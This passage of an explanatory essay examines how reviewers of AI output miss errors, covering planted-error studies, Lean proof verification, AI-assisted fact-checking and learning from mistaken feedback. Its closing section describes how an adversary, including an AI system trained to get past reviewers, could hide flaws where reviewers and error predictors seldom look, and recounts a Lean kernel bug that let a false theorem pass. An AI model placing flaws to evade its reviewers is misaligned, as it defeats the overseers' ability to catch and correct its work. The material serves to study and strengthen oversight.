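Planted errors are only useful if they resemble real ones. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), students received AI-written code with deliberately added bugs, most of which resembled slips they might realistically meet. Dong and colleagues left out any planted error that experts could not verify from the video alone, but their videos contained a real error of that kind. A narrator placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of meiosis, although it happens before the division begins. All 12 experts accepted the explanation when they scored alone, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI judge flagged the error. The 44% therefore describes errors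 that an attentive expert could have found, and the rate for all errors may well be lower.

### Better reviewers

Researchers can also compare ordinary reviewers with better ones. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked online workers to judge whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. The workers, who could search the web, agreed with the labels of high-quality human raters 75.1% of the time, while an AI system that searched the web agreed with them 87.7% of the time.

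This method counts the better raters as right whenever they and the AI disagree, which is reasonable while the raters are clearly stronger than the AI. As the AI improves, however, a growing share of its apparent errors will be the raters' mistakes.

Agreement among experts gives some idea of how far to trust them. Researchers often measure it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) reports values of 0.69 to 0.83 for experts who applied detailed written standards to AI answers about the news. Dong's experts reached only 0.38 when they scored the videos alone. But experts can also agree on a mistake, as the 12 who accepted the error about meiosis did.

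In mathematics, experts can usually settle whether a proof is correct, but it takes them a lot of time. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, each refereed by two or three mathematicians, who found 24 separate errors in 13 of the proofs. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes a scenario in which an AI writes 100 papers a day and 99 are correct. A mathematician couldn't safely build on any of them without checking it first, and checking a proof at the frontier of research may be almost as hard as writing it.

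### Proofs that a computer checks

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof would be far too long on paper for any human to check. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps.

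The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several independent checkers written in different languages, because these are unlikely to share a bug. Two of the checkers have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof.

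A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still have to judge whether it proves the right statement. Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly writes "the sum of a prime and an odd number". The new statement is trivial, since any such number *n* is 3 plus the odd number *n* − 3. A proof checker would accept a proof of it, but Goldbach's conjecture would still be open.

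According to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*, the Lean and Mathlib communities checked the wording of the problem, whether the code compiled, whether the theorem proved was the expected one, and whether the proof was valid. Human judgment mattered most for the wording. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had included a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis 16 months before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted that statement to fit the proof. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) adds that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland also tested the proof on statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which probably would not have followed if the wording had been subtly too weak.

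Reviewers of less famous results have less evidence to rely on. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a tool from the startup Axiom that translates a problem into Lean before proving it. Somebody therefore has to compare the translation with the original problem. People also make translation mistakes. In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026), a few participants stated a theorem incorrectly and then correctly proved the wrong statement.

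Bugs in software are also hard to detect when the code alone does not show what it is supposed to do, because the reviewer can only guess. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on short functions with one planted bug each. Claude found all five textbook bugs in every run. Other functions violated only professional conventions, for example by applying a flat tax rate where the law uses brackets. Detection of these bugs ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. The experiments were very small, with five functions in each, but the result is unsurprising.

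When a computer checks a proof, people only need to judge a short statement and the definitions it relies on, rather than follow millions of steps. For most work that people oversee, such as a medical summary or a business plan, nobody can write such a statement.

### Outcomes known later

Some errors are found after a reviewer has approved the work, when a program fails or another researcher refutes a result. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers. Human researchers confirmed 263, more than four per paper, although most were not substantive. In a separate test, the checker found 60% of 90 mistakes planted in papers. If it missed real mistakes at the same rate, the published papers contained about seven mistakes each.

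Selective labels are a problem here too, because a program that the reviewer rejects never runs, so no one sees whether it would have failed. Serious errors in approved work may also take years to appear, long after the model that made them has gone out of use.

### Which errors reviewers miss

The studies of reviewers are smaller and more varied than the chess studies, and no feature in them predicts errors as clearly as the share of losing moves does in solved endings. They point to several features that seem to matter:

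| Feature | Evidence | Who reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the error | Reviewers caught 29% of the smallest planted errors and 55% of the largest | 12 teaching experts |
| Something missing | No system caught 7 of 100 planted errors, all of them omissions | AI systems |
| Outside knowledge needed | All reviewers accepted the error about meiosis | 12 teaching experts |
| Little time for checking | The reviewer caught 32% of errors with one lookup and all of them with nine | One AI model |
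| Slow, unsure judgments | Accuracy was lower on slow answers and rose with stated confidence | Members of the public |

The second row comes from *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), which tested AI reviewers on ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors. A reader can check a wrong number against the other numbers in a paper, but nothing on the page shows that a paragraph is missing. This probably applies to human reviewers too, though the paper didn't test them.

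*Counting the Bandages* (2026) varied how many lines of a financial brief an AI reviewer could check against the correct figures, with one lookup per line. The reviewer was told to count each lookup as three minutes of work and each missed error as ten hours. Checking all nine lines takes 27 minutes, so it is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 27/600, or 4.5%. With one lookup, the reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors, twice as many as a random lookup would have found. With three it caught 48%, and with nine it caught them all. The first lookup was the most valuable, but the reviewer could not reliably guess where the remaining errors were. The experiment used only 25 faulty drafts for each number of lookups, and the paper makes no claim about people.

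A long output has a similar effect if the reviewer doesn't get more time to check it, because she checks a smaller share of it. But if she knows where errors usually occur, she can catch a much larger share of the errors than the share of the output she checks.

A reviewer's confidence and speed can help predict her mistakes. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) asked members of the public to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Their accuracy rose from about 30% when they rated their confidence 2 out of 7 to 82% when they rated it 7. Slow answers were less accurate than quick ones, as with chess professionals. But in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), people who tried to spot AI-written product reviews were overconfident, and their confidence had no significant link with their accuracy. They did little better than guessing, so their accuracy varied too little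 for confidence to predict it. An observer should therefore check that reviewers can do the task before relying on their confidence.

Polished work may also hide mistakes. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that an AI grader sometimes gave too much credit to elaborate arguments whose central claim was false. The grader also made the most errors on proofs by o3, the OpenAI model it was based on. But it was too harsh about as often as it was too generous, so the excess credit for elaborate arguments is a weakness on one kind of proof rather than general leniency. Testing whether polish misleads people in the same way would require varying the writing while keeping the error the same.

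### Whether AI assistance helps reviewers

Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of AI assistance on the fact-checking task. They let the AI decide the sentences it was most confident about and gave people the other 280. People were right 71.3% of the time on those 280, and the AI 60.5%. This division alone raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%.

Showing people the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, was the only form of assistance that significantly improved their ratings of the 280 sentences. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. Showing the reasoning and verdicts as well raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right but made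 people significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Evidence seems to help because reviewers still have to reach their own conclusions, much as chess players did when warnings improved their moves. Accuracy on the whole set reached 91.3% when several people rated each sentence and saw the evidence. Part of that gain probably came from practice, since many raters had done the task before. In a later round, unaided raters were right 82.7% of the time on the whole set, up from 75.1% in the first round. By then the evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's verdicts and confidence made raters less accurate.

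The best arrangement also left errors that no form of assistance could prevent, because no person reviewed the sentences the AI was confident about. The AI was right on about 92% of those sentences, which leaves about 125 errors. People made about 43 errors on the rest, so roughly three-quarters of the remaining errors were the AI's.

In Dong's study, the experts' average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's comments on unaltered scores. The researcher who set the reference had also read the AI's comments. The improvement shrank to 0.05 to 0.10 points when the references were built only from the experts' own first scores. No group rescored the videos without the AI, so some of the improvement may come from scoring a second time.

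### Learning from mistaken feedback

Developers who know how reviewers go wrong can try to correct for it in training. Lang and Forré propose modelling what the reviewer believes about each output, then treating her score as a judgment of what she thought she saw. In the robot example, positive feedback for a hand in front of the ball would count in favour of grasping the ball.

This example simplifies one of theirs and uses invented numbers. A reviewer scoring code gives 3 points if it works, adds 1 if it is simple, and takes off 5 if she notices a security hole.

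| Code | What it contains | What the reviewer believes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works | Works | 3 |
| B | Works, simple | Works, simple | 4 |
| C | Works, hidden security hole | Works | 3 |
| D | Works, obvious security hole | Works, security hole | −2 |

A program that learns from A, B and C and treats the scores as accurate will learn that a security hole does not make code worse, since C has one and scores as well as A. If it also sees D, it has two pieces of code with the same contents, C and D, with scores of 3 and −2. It averages them to 0.5 and estimates that a hole makes code 2.5 points worse.

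A program that is given the reviewer's beliefs can do better. From A, B and C alone, it cannot infer how much security holes matter to her, because she believed none of the three had one. It therefore treats this as unknown. With D added, it infers that a hole lowers her score by 5 points. The true value of C is then −2, although the reviewer gave it a 3.

The formal version represents each output by a list of numbers that give the strength of each feature, such as simplicity. If *R* is the list of weights that the reviewer puts on the features, then

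true value = (true features) · *R*

score = (believed features) · *R*,

where the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. Lang and Forré prove that the scores determine the true value of every output exactly when any two sets of weights that fit all the scores also agree on all the true values. For this it is enough that the true features of every output are a combination of believed features from outputs the reviewer has scored. Code C's true features match what she believed about D, so D's score gives C's value. Without D, no combination would work.

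The true preference can be recovered under these assumptions:

- The reviewer's preferences are a weighted sum of features, and the program knows which features these are.
- The program knows the true features of every output.
- It knows what the reviewer believed about each output she scored.
- Her scores accurately reflect her preferences about what she believed she saw.
- Her beliefs across the scored outputs are varied enough to satisfy the condition above.

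The second assumption is very demanding. A program that can identify code with a hidden security hole has already done the hardest part of the review, and the feedback adds only information about how much the reviewer minds. The feedback is still useful when a strong system can detect a flaw but cannot tell how people would weigh it against other things.

Error predictors could help with the third assumption. Suppose reviewers give working code 3 points, subtract 5 if they notice a certain kind of hole, and notice it 40% of the time. Working code with such a hole then scores 3 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 on average. A program given the 40% figure can divide the average loss of 2 points by 0.4 to recover the true penalty of 5. If it wrongly uses 80%, it gets 2.5. If reviewers never notice these holes, the average score doesn't drop, and the program can learn the penalty only from some other kind of example.

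Lang and Forré don't expect anyone to know a reviewer's beliefs exactly, but they show that a broader model is enough if it can represent every combination of preferences and scores that the true model allows while leaving no ambiguity. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

### The same knowledge in an adversary's hands

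Anyone who knows where reviewers make mistakes can use that knowledge to mislead them. Strong chess players already do something similar within the rules. Jacobs reports in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* that grandmasters now deliberately choose slightly inferior lines that are unfamiliar and hard to handle over the board. At the 2024 Candidates Tournament, Praggnanandhaa played a move that engines had long considered flawed. The commentator Peter Leko, a former world title challenger, said he had not seen it in 25 years. Praggnanandhaa's opponent could not rely on his preparation, and Praggnanandhaa won.

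A dishonest person could put a flaw where reviewers seldom look, and so could an AI system whose training rewarded it for getting past reviewers. Publishing a detailed account of reviewers' weaknesses makes this easier, which is a drawback of this research.

Defenders can also use this map of weak spots, and they often have more control over the situation. They can assign the weak spots to a specialist, a second reviewer or a computer check. Litvak's results suggest that mixing reviewers helps, since the best single AI system caught 71 of his 100 planted errors and all the systems together caught 93. He did not measure false alarms, which would also have accumulated.

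Defending against an adversary requires a different use of the map, however. Suppose 90% of ordinary errors are in routine work and 10% in unfamiliar work, and the reviewers can divide their time in two ways:

| How reviewers divide their time | Errors missed in routine work | Errors missed in unfamiliar work | Ordinary errors missed | Adversary's best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on routine work | 10% | 50% | 14% | 50% |
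| More evenly | 20% | 25% | 20.5% | 25% |

The first row is better against ordinary errors, and the second is much better against someone who chooses where to put the flaw. A defender who fits a model to past errors and sends reviewers where it predicts the most errors will end up close to the first row.

A predictor fitted to ordinary errors will probably work only partly when an adversary chooses the cases. Some causes of error are limits of the reviewer, such as too little time or missing knowledge, and these remain no matter who made the flaw. But a predictor also relies on signs that usually accompany errors, such as the reviewer's hesitation, and an adversary will look for flawed cases that lack those signs. An adversary who can consult the predictor can pick flawed cases that it rates as safe, so its forecasts would be least reliable where the predicted risk of error is lowest.

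A proof checker can have a long record of correct results and still be open to attack. In July 2026, the developers of Lean (2026) fixed a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel, which checks proofs, accept a false theorem. Honest users presumably had little reason to run into the bug, so the record gave little warning of it. A second checker did not have the same bug, but the developers noted that an attacker could exploit unrelated bugs in both checkers at once. Independent checkers therefore protect better against accidents than against someone who studies them all.

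Planted errors can test for this if the people who plant them try to avoid detection. Dong and colleagues kept only errors that experts could verify, which is sensible for measuring attention, but an adversary would keep the errors that experts can't verify. A team would get a more realistic miss rate by trying to get flaws past both the reviewers and the predictor, and adding each success to the training data. That rate would still depend on the team's skill, and a more capable adversary might find flaws that the team did not think of.
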